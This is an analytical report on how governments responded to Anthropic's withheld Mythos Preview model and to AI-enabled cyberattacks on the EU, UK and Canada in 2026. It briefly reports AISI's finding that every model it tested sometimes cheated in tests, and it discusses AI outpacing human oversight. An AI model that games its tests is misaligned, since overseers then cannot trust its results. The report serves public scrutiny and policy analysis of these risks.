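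### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In Britain, AISI's directors wrote the most prominent piece of internal advice, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Burnham quoted its conclusion to a committee of MPs the day it was published, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The directors probably wrote it expecting the public to read it.

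Their main concern was AI that helps to build better AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains how better models could speed up the work that leads to still better ones. If AI did all of that work without human involvement, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

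They supported this with figures from the leading companies. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, but Anthropic had not seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

The average researcher at OpenAI was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's prices for access to its models, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the researchers were paid, excluding shares.

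These figures are strong evidence that the companies use AI far more than they did, but they don't show how much faster research is going. Suppose all of Anthropic's research tasks once took equal time, and Claude now does its 26% of them instantly while the rest take as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because Claude takes time to do its work and people still have to supervise it.

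OpenAI's numbers are even harder to interpret. They measure how much work the agents do, and some of that work may be of little use. The comparison with salaries also uses customer prices, but OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, so it will naturally use agents more freely than it would at customer prices.

AISI had some evidence of its own about the pace of progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connects the Prime Minister's remarks to AISI's time-horizon trend for hacking tasks, which had steepened by February. The steeper trend supports the claim that models are improving quickly, but it is little evidence of why, since it would look the same whether the gains came from AI researchers or from people with bigger computers.

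The directors also warned that progress could be dangerous well before AI does all the research. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems for some of the checking, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next model. Governments may not notice these problems, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

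On safety, the directors wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also said there is no known way to fully ensure that a model does what its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. AISI's own finding that every model it checked sometimes cheated in tests fits that claim. The lack of evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger models is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

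AISI's directors said they believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They thought AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but that shortages of computing power or training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow it down. They also acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' own estimates.

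That last point is a serious weakness, because AISI can repeat a hacking test but can't easily check a count of research tasks inside Anthropic. The companies might overstate their use of AI to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks. Some of them covered openness about automated research and could eventually give AISI better information.

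Burnham repeated the directors' uncertainty when he quoted them to MPs, but he also told the committee that the world was "at the tipping point", a firmer claim than the conclusion he had just read out. He was building support for an international agreement on AI at the time, so the letter was politically useful to him. That doesn't discredit the advice, but it may help explain why it became public in a day, while the email to Canada's banks came out only after months and a formal request.

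### Briefing notes and what is still secret

Briefing notes are usually the hardest of these documents to get, but Australia released one that officials wrote for ministers before a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 1 April, six days before the company announced Mythos Preview. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026) lists encouraging Anthropic to invest in Australia as the first aim under the heading "What we want". Its key messages promote the country's land, talent and renewable energy.

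The visible text does not mention Mythos Preview. Officials did tell ministers that Amodei expected very capable AI to arrive before many institutions were ready, but they took this from his public statements. They blacked out everything under the heading "Sensitivities", citing possible harm to international relations, and removed passages about Anthropic's business and the government's deliberations. Any private warning to ministers about a coming model would most likely have been in the redacted text.

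Redaction tends to remove the frankest parts of a document and leave those that were easiest to defend, so a reader can come away thinking that ministers cared more about data centres than they did. The brief is good evidence that Australia wanted investment from Anthropic, but it isn't enough to determine whether ministers were worried about the company's models.

Canada publishes the titles of many briefing notes in a searchable database, but a title reveals little. The Privy Council Office's *Meeting with Google DeepMind* (2026) shows that the Prime Minister's officials prepared a note about the AI company in July. The note came from the office's economic policy staff, which hints at a meeting about business, but the government has not published it alongside its title.

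Officials can black out titles too. One record from the Department of Finance Canada (2026) shows that the department's lawyers asked its most senior official for a decision, but the whole title is missing. In another, OSFI's *For Superintendent Information* (2026), the visible words show only that the note concerned a financial institution. Nothing in either record suggests it is about AI, but because of redactions like these, a search of the database can't prove that no note about Mythos exists.

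In Canada, no document title that names Mythos or Anthropic appears to be public, and there appear to be no public minutes of the resiliency group's April meeting or unredacted copy of OSFI's email. In the United States, there appears to be no public record of exactly what Bessent and Powell told the banks or what evidence they had. The British government has published AISI's test results and its directors' letter, but apparently not the advice ministers received about Mythos Preview in the days before they wrote to businesses.

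The early April records would be the most valuable, because they could show whether officials had checked any of Anthropic's claims before they began warning banks. Officials may have had their own test results or intelligence, or they may have had little more than the company's announcement and decided that waiting for better evidence was too risky.

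## Public warnings and ministerial statements

Of the governments that commented publicly on Mythos Preview in April, only Britain's had published a test of it. Officials elsewhere relied on that test, on talks with Anthropic or on the company's announcement. Some admitted this, while others sounded confident without explaining why.

### The British letters

On 15 April Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote in an open letter to business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave operators of essential services a different account of the same test. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) said AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities".

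The AI Security Institute (AISI) used neither adverb in its own write-up, calling the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when hacking performance was already rising fast. It found "continued improvement" on short hacking tasks, which fits Ofcom's word, and "significant improvement" on long simulated attacks, which fits the ministers' word.

The ministers' word has proved more accurate. It slightly overstated the evidence published in April, because ten attempts at the long attack were too few to rule out luck. But the newer version did even better, and Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws, the skill that Ofcom had called incremental. Kendall may also have known more than AISI published, since AISI is part of her department. Black called the result "a clear escalation in capability" in her next sentence, so her adverb was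 probably just a poor choice.

The government edited the web page for the ministers' letter on 22 April, the day after Ofcom wrote, and did not say what it had changed. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* had already used the stronger word on 17 April, so the edit did not introduce it.

Kendall and Jarvis were less careful with their other claim, that AISI assessed "frontier model capabilities" as doubling every 4 months instead of every 8. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, which rounds to 5. AISI may have given ministers a newer estimate that took Mythos Preview into account, in which case 4 could be fair.

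The doubling AISI measured was in the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete, in what it called a "narrow cyber suite". The bigger problem with the ministers' letter is that a business leader could easily have read it as a claim that AI models in general were becoming twice as capable every four months. Even for hacking, a model that can handle tasks twice as long won't necessarily do twice the damage.

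Both letters also left out AISI's caveat that the simulated networks had no active defenders. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* quotes the Oxford professor Ciaran Martin, who compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper but hasn't yet faced a great one. The caveat would have helped readers judge whether the warning applied to them. AISI had said the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside the network, so a small firm with old software had good reason to worry. The ministers also didn't mention that Anthropic was keeping the model from the public.

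Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to have their boards discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to a serious attack. They also asked companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basic protections such as up-to-date software, and to follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, its free service for alerting organisations to possible attacks. They acknowledged that the government recommended the same measures against ordinary attacks, and they made no requests of AI developers.

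Ofcom used the milder word but made firmer demands than the ministers. Black reminded the operators of their existing security duties, said Ofcom expected them to take measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, and promised to check on their progress. A company that ignored Ofcom's letter, unlike one that ignored the ministers', risked trouble with its regulator as well as an attack.

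### The NCSC's messages

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a companion piece to the ministers' letter, arguing that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security. A week later he called models like Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). Yet he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities".

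That reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need a new kind of attack if there are more flaws of the old kinds than defenders can fix at once. Horne's own chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, made much the same point soon afterwards, when he told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). His warning was more useful than most because it described a specific event that companies could staff for.

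Horne was also more hopeful than the ministers. In a speech reported in ADS Group's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, he saw an opportunity for AI to be "a net positive for cyber defence". Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he said this depended on technology suppliers using AI to find flaws themselves. Most businesses that received the ministers' letter had no control over whether suppliers did so.

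### Canada's reassurance and the replies

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic's executives on 14 April and reassured the public afterwards. "I've left feeling confident that we have robust safety measures here in government," he said (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says*). He added that he had been just as confident before the meeting.

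Solomon pointed to the abilities of the Canadian institute and the Cyber Centre. But no Canadian department or company was then on the list of organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and he would not say whether he had asked Anthropic to add one. A government can defend its networks well without using the model that attackers might use against them. The Cyber Centre may have told Solomon privately that the government's networks were well defended, but he gave the public no evidence of this.

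The Cyber Centre was much less comforting in its advisory that April, *Frontier artificial intelligence*. It described Mythos's abilities as "unprecedented" and told organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks might get past their preventive controls. It said operators of critical infrastructure might have to run "in a compromised or disconnected state", possibly for long periods. The two accounts did not strictly contradict each other, because Solomon was talking about the government's systems and the Cyber Centre about everybody's. But anyone who heard only the minister would have underestimated how worried the government's experts were.

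The advisory cited no Canadian test of Mythos. It relied on a British NCSC blog post for information about attacks on industrial systems. The post said that AI performance was much more limited in such attacks, but that the newest models were making progress.

A reassurance needs better evidence than a warning does. A company that acted on an exaggerated warning about Mythos would have updated its software sooner than necessary, but if Solomon's reassurance was wrong, a company that relied on it would have put off work that could have kept an intruder out.

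Solomon also endorsed Anthropic's decision. In Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026), he called working with defenders first, instead of releasing the model broadly, "the responsible path", and said it gave people protecting critical systems a head start. That judgement is reasonable when the alternative is immediate public release, and it doesn't require laboratory testing.

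But the endorsement also covered Anthropic's choice of defenders, and Canada was not among them. Canadians would still benefit indirectly, because their banks and hospitals use software from companies such as Microsoft that were using the model to look for flaws, but software that a Canadian bank had written for itself would not be checked this way. Solomon did not say whether he had looked into this, or whether he thought Anthropic had picked the right organisations. A government that might want access later has some reason not to criticise the company that grants it.

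The Conservative industry critic, Raquel Dancho, replied the next day. She was glad Solomon seemed to take the threat seriously, but thought Canada lacked the up-to-date laws to deal with such models, Osman (2026) reports in *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic’s Mythos, says Conservative industry critic*. She said the government had not yet released its AI strategy, and that the previous Liberal government's attempt to regulate AI had been a "disaster" that never got through Parliament. A new cybersecurity bill was still in the Senate.

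Dancho was right that the laws and the strategy were late, but it is unclear how much having them sooner would have helped. A law requiring infrastructure operators to improve their security would have addressed the threat more directly, but Canada would still have lacked access to Mythos Preview, and ministers would still not have known how dangerous the model was.

Public safety minister Gary Anandasangaree undercut Solomon's message in the Senate a week later. He admitted that he couldn't say the government had the answers and called the evolving threats "quite worrisome", according to the Senate transcript. When asked about Mythos and Project Glasswing, he turned to the separate issue of making social media platforms report information to the police. His answer was probably more accurate than Solomon's, though less polished.

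The Cyber Centre got access to Mythos at the start of June. *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon then called this a "very important step" towards making sure Canadian systems were protected. If access was that important, not having it in April was a reason for less confidence at that time.

### The Five Eyes and Cyber Centre statements

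On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint call to action. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The heads of six of their agencies signed the call, including Horne and Rajiv Gupta of the Cyber Centre. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

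The agencies named no model and cited no test. AISI's results support the claim that hacking abilities were changing within months. The agencies' prediction about the industry's expectations is nearly impossible to check because they did not say what those expectations were. The Cyber Centre had made almost the same prediction in its April advisory.

Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in its own statement that frontier AI could in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond "from days or weeks to hours", but it gave no example. The two statements contain mostly the same advice for organisations.

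| Request to organisations | Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | Cyber Centre, 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| Install security updates faster | Yes | Yes |
| Cut unnecessary exposure to the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Deal with old systems that no longer get updates | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthen logins | Yes | Yes |
| Review who can reach critical systems | Yes | No |
| Test plans for responding to an attack | Yes | Yes |
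| Use AI for defence | Yes | Yes |
| Separate key systems so that an attack spreads less | In part | Yes |
| Collect activity logs in one place | No | Yes |
| Set rules for staff who use AI tools | No | Yes |
| Check that service providers are secure | No | Yes |
| Report incidents quickly | No | Yes |

Neither statement contains specific requests for AI developers. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies called on "leaders across industry – including vendors" to act, and said companies should build security into products from the start. AI companies are vendors too, but the agencies did not ask them to share test results, warn governments before a release or limit access to a model. The Cyber Centre mentioned AI vendors only as companies it works with, including through Project Glasswing.

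These agencies help people defend networks and have no general authority over AI models, so it makes sense that they wrote to network owners. They may also have made requests of developers in private. Still, the Five Eyes statement doesn't mention restricting models, although two of its six signatories led American agencies and the US government had export controls in force on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the time.

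### Germany, Japan and Australia

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said within days of Anthropic's announcement that the agency had not been able to test Mythos and had learned how it worked by talking to the developers (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). She still expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with software flaws. Her openness about how little the BSI knew let readers see that its alarm depended on Anthropic's account, and discount it accordingly.

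The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the same day as the British ministers' letter. It similarly attributed its warning to reports, writing that frontier models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws from months to hours.

After meeting the heads of Japan's three biggest banks on 24 April, finance minister Satsuki Katayama called AI-assisted attacks "a threat that is already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She said nobody yet knew exactly where or how the disruption would appear. She argued that finance needed special attention because its systems are so closely connected that one attack could quickly move markets and damage confidence.

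When a reporter asked whether Japan would restrict such models, Katayama replied that it wasn't clear restrictions were possible, because future systems might be freely available to anyone, like the operating system Linux. She instead set up a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance.

In May the Japanese government extended the effort beyond banks with a package called Project YATA-Shield, which drew on British and American alerts, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the package included a request for software companies to fix flaws and develop patches. This filled a gap in other governments' advice, because a hospital can't install an update that its supplier hasn't written. But the request was addressed to makers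 of ordinary software, not to AI developers.

Australia gave the fullest official account of AISI's test. On 30 April its signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), explained that Mythos was the first model to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. This explanation would have cleared up the difference between the British letters. ASD also repeated AISI's caveat that the test had no defenders.

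But ASD then offered more reassurance than the evidence supported. It wrote that the model often failed in more complex environments and needed extra prompting, and concluded that properly set up existing defences still hindered AI-assisted attacks. AISI's report mentions no extra prompting, and its test couldn't show how well defences worked because the networks had so few of them. A newer version of the model soon finished the industrial range that the first version had failed to complete.

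ASD also doubted that restricted release would help for long. It wrote that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws, so it was no longer safe to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind. If that is right, the head start that Solomon praised was short, at least for finding flaws.

### The European Union

The European Commission pressed developers harder than the other governments did in their public warnings, but only in July. Its early information about Mythos came from Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited in the EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, the company had briefed the Commission on the model's abilities and risks.

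The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, described AISI's findings more accurately than the British ministers had. It said that in controlled tests the length of the tasks models could handle was doubling over months rather than years. It also listed the powers the Commission would have over the most advanced models from 2 August. The Commission could demand information and access for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market.

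The Commission was more critical of restricted release than Solomon. It accepted that limiting access might be justified on safety grounds, but complained that companies often did not explain how they chose who received it. That could leave European authorities and infrastructure operators without tools they needed to protect themselves. Canada was in much the same position in April, but Solomon had called the arrangement responsible.

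The plan is less forceful than the powers behind it. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it consists mostly of recommendations and that Brussels still relied on negotiation for access to American models. The Commission promised a blueprint for how developers should give European organisations access, but said it would place no new obligations on developers.

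By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Anthropic's model ENISA was using, so outsiders couldn't tell which safeguards were on.

### Speed, cost and effect

The first public warnings came quickly. ASD published its first guidance two days after Anthropic's announcement, and British ministers wrote to businesses eight days after it. The joint Five Eyes statement came after eleven weeks and was vaguer than much of what its members had already published individually.

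Warnings also take little effort for a government to issue, but the organisations that receive them have to do the work. In its April advisory, the Cyber Centre told organisations to shorten the testing they do before installing an update. OSFI had warned Canadian banks about the outages that frequent updates can cause, so a bank that read both documents had to decide for itself how much testing to do.

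It is much less clear how many organisations acted. The Record's report on the ministers' letter noted that British officials had been urging the same basic measures for years and that companies still applied them unevenly. Mythos may have given boards a reason to listen this time, and a warning about a named model, backed by a test result, was probably more persuasive than another general reminder. The government could check whether organisations responded by comparing the numbers of new Cyber Essentials certificates and Early Warning sign-ups before and after 15 April.

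## The cyberattacks of late 2026 as evidence

By the end of November the European Commission, Britain and Canada had all reported attacks on their own systems and said the attackers used AI. These attacks could help test the spring warnings and show whether keeping Mythos Preview from the public did any good, but officials have published little about how the attackers got in.

### What the attackers took or disrupted

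| Target | Detected | Made public | Services disrupted | Data loss confirmed by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 22 October | 19 November | Several internal applications | None so far for staff "as a whole" |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Date not public | 27 November | Some online services | None so far |
| Canada's export-permit system | 25 November | 30 November | The permit website, until 28 November | About 125,000 documents |

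The Commission confirmed the attack on its systems only after Politico had reported it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said investigators had no evidence of a breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole", according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). That statement does not rule out a breach affecting some staff. CNA's *EU Commission confirms it was targeted in cyberattack* notes that Politico had reported that the attack might have compromised large amounts of personal data, which the Commission has not confirmed. Regnier also would not say which services the attackers had targeted. Press reports in The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* suggest that the targets were the staff systems for pay, leave and medical expenses, and that the disruption lasted about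 ten days.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, first announced a disruption and later said a cyberattack had caused it. Payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The department had no evidence that customers' data was lost, though it was still investigating.

Canada had the worst confirmed loss. The attackers got into a Global Affairs Canada website where companies apply for permits to export military goods. The broadcaster CBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that hackers had stolen at least 125,000 files (The Straits Times' *Carney says hackers breached some Canadian government data*). On 1 December the foreign minister, Anita Anand, confirmed roughly that number and said the breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations (AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised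 in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026)).

The documents could be valuable to a foreign government or a competitor. An application shows what a company exports, who is buying it and where it goes, as the head of one military contractor explained in HeadTopics' *Canada Contains AI-Enabled Cyberattack on NEXCOL Trade Portal*.

Other early claims about the Canadian attack did not hold up. Defence minister David McGuinty said on 1 December that his department was among those hit (CityNews, *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, 2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the suspected intrusion there apparently had not been confirmed (ABC Color, *Carney no descarta responder a los ciberataques sufridos por Canadá*, 2026). The Cyber Centre said the military's recruitment website had gone offline as a precaution and had lost no data.

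Defenders caused some of the disruption themselves. Carney said that installing urgent fixes often meant suspending services, because governments now had to act much faster.

### Why officials blamed AI

None of the three has publicly named an attacker or an AI model, and they have given very different amounts of evidence that AI was involved.

The Commission's case is the most specific. Regnier called the attack an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX. ARTEX is a free framework that connects AI agents to hacking tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

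Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) explains that ARTEX works with different language models. Even firm proof that the attackers used ARTEX would therefore not establish which model was making the decisions.

Britain has given the least evidence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", WSOC-TV (2026) reports, but the government has not said which tools or how it knows. Its investigators may have good evidence that they are not ready to publish.

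Canada's chief information officer was more cautious, saying the activity on federal networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyber Breach on Government Digital Systems*, Anand said officials found the export-permit breach after they detected this wider activity. The chief information officer described how such tools repeat many stages of an attack across many targets, but gave no details of this intrusion. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst outside the government, offered a plausible guess that speed and non-human behaviour alerted the government's staff.

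Speed alone is fairly weak evidence. The FBI found that some attackers using ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026), but a skilled person with prepared scripts can also be fast. Stronger evidence would be an intruder that met an unexpected error, changed its approach within seconds and did the same on hundreds of systems at once, because ordinary scripts don't adapt like that and people can't work at that pace.

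The tool does little to identify who was using it. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and to North Korea use ARTEX, and criminals can download it too. Carney said certain techniques can narrow the list of suspects, but McGuinty warned that Canada's signals intelligence agency might be unable to name the attacker publicly. Wesley Wark, a national security analyst, pointed out that naming a sophisticated attacker can reveal how investigators caught it.

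### Why a count of reports is not a count of attacks

The NCSC has described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Much of what it knows comes from organisations that choose to report an incident. In the year to August it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 (about 4%) were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

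Reports of AI-assisted attacks can rise much faster than the attacks. Suppose there are 100 such attacks in one month, and victims recognise and report the use of AI in 10 of them. The next month there are 200 attacks, and after weeks of news coverage victims report the use of AI in 60. Reports have risen sixfold while attacks have only doubled. A single automated campaign can also produce many reports, some of which may describe failed attempts. Reports can also undercount attacks, because organisations don't report intrusions they haven't noticed.

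Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies, which said reported attacks had risen by anything from 27% to fivefold, though some saw little change in serious incidents (Khaama Press' *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*). Together with the NCSC's account, the survey is good evidence that attackers were trying more often, but much weaker evidence that serious damage rose by a similar amount.

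### Were the warnings right and the defences too slow?

The governments correctly warned in spring that AI would speed up attacks and expose organisations with poor security. By 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was saying that attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026)).

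The NCSC's guidance of 24 November supports him. The NCSC said the automated frameworks were mostly exploiting easy targets such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Organisations could have fixed many of these problems years ago.

But the most prominent advice of the spring and summer, given by both the Five Eyes agencies and the Cyber Centre, was to install security updates faster. That would have done little against such attacks, because an update doesn't change a weak password. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said attackers in the autumn were not even relying on known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. The same agencies' advice to strengthen logins and reduce exposure to the internet was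 closer to what organisations turned out to need.

It is harder to say whether slow defences explain the three government attacks. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government's approach* (October 2025) found "important gaps" in how the federal government monitored its systems and responded to active attacks. That finding makes Solomon's confidence the following April look poorly founded. But it doesn't show that the attackers used one of those gaps to get into the export-permit system, and Carney says the government's other defences held. Canada was installing security patches in response, so unpatched software may have played a larger part there than in the British incidents the NCSC described.

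### Did restricting a few models only delay the harm?

Another explanation is that restricting Mythos Preview delayed the attacks until similar hacking ability spread. The dates fit this explanation. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, so models comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November, counting from Anthropic's announcement in April. The FBI says the ARTEX campaigns had begun by August, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September.

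The NCSC also said attackers were often combining these frameworks with cheap open models, which no American company could have restricted. Others bought access to AI models from illegal resellers. If those resellers were selling a company's closed model, the problem was the company's poor control over its customers, which it could still improve.

However, the dates also fit a simpler explanation. Free frameworks such as ARTEX appeared this year and made it easy to point an existing model at thousands of targets. Mythos Preview stood out for its skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, and trying default passwords doesn't require that skill. If older models were good enough for the autumn attacks, restricting Mythos Preview did not delay those attacks.

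Restriction may still have prevented worse attacks. If attackers had had a model like Mythos Preview in April, they might have broken into better-defended organisations before Project Glasswing's participants had fixed their software. A wave of attacks on easy targets can't show whether that would have happened.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool after release. Its original online repository came down in October after reports of misuse, but copies remained available. CERT-EU still expected more attackers to adopt it.

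Slow defences are therefore the better-supported explanation for the general rise in attacks, at least in Britain. There is too little public evidence to choose between the two explanations for the attacks on the Commission, the British department and the Canadian permit system. Both could be true of the same attack if a newly available model found a weakness that the victim should have fixed.

### The forensic evidence that would help

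The most useful fact would be how the attackers first got in. A default password or an update months overdue would point to slow defences. If the attackers used a flaw nobody else knew about, faster updates could not have stopped them, and their model's ability would matter much more.

Investigators would also need to know which model the attackers used. The FBI's advice on ARTEX includes preserving sign-in and audit records from Microsoft's services. Those can show which accounts an intruder used and when, but they probably won't identify the model. That would take the attacker's own server or the records of whoever supplied the model. Investigators may be able to locate such a server, because researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November.

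A laboratory could then repeat the attack by building a copy of the victim's system on a cyber range and running ARTEX several times with each of a series of models, from old to new. If a model that anyone could download before April broke in reliably, restricting Mythos Preview made little difference to that attack. If only models as capable as Mythos Preview succeeded, the restriction probably delayed the attack.

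Britain may come closest to producing such evidence. Burnham told the Department for Work and Pensions to commission an expert-led review and asked for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. The government has not said how much of the review or the assessment it will publish.

### Canada's response and its National Security Strategy

Carney said on 1 December that Canada had identified this threat in the National Security Strategy it released about four weeks earlier (WPXI's *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack*). The strategy names cybersecurity as a growing concern (Western Standard's *Carney confirms federal data compromised in suspected AI-enabled cyberattack*). The Cyber Centre had been warning about AI-driven attacks since April, so naming the concern in November took little foresight, and it is little evidence that the government had prepared for such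 attacks.

Carney promised to say more later that week about the work of Canadian agencies. On 2 December he called for international coordination after discussing the problem with the leaders of the United States, France and Britain. La Opinión's *Canadá pide respuesta internacional para frenar ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he thought the next six months would determine whether the main AI powers could reach agreements to reduce the risks. He acknowledged that the Trump administration took a different view of regulation.

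On 3 December Carney told reporters that the cyber threat had changed "quite dramatically over the last six months" and that Canada would use its offensive capabilities "if appropriate" (BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026)). McGuinty had said nearly the opposite the day before, when he answered a question about retaliation by saying that Canada "does not pursue that kind of attack in a situation like this", according to Juno News' *Liberals won't retaliate*. Carney also said the authorities would brief the parliamentary committee on national security and intelligence when appropriate, which could give some legislators an account that the public won't see.

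Solomon, the AI minister, made the firmest commitment that week when he announced $2 million for the Canadian institute to study AI-enabled attacks and develop new defences. He also called for a global technology stability board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. He would not say whether other countries had agreed to create it (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). When reporters asked whether the government's own cyber defences needed more money, he suggested Carney would have more to say soon.

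## Cases in which the company decided

Anthropic's published safety rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, take harmful actions by itself or greatly speed up AI research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. The assessment under the policy did not cover hacking.

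Anthropic therefore restricted the model on its own judgement. The company deserves credit for acting on a danger its rules didn't cover. But because no rule required the restriction, none determined when it should end or who should have access in the meantime.

### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

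Testers found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. One test started from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. However, almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. The result is therefore better evidence of the gap between the two models than of the danger to Firefox users.

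Anthropic announced the restriction six weeks after staff began using the model. Few governments could have discovered such an ability, assessed it and acted on it in that time.

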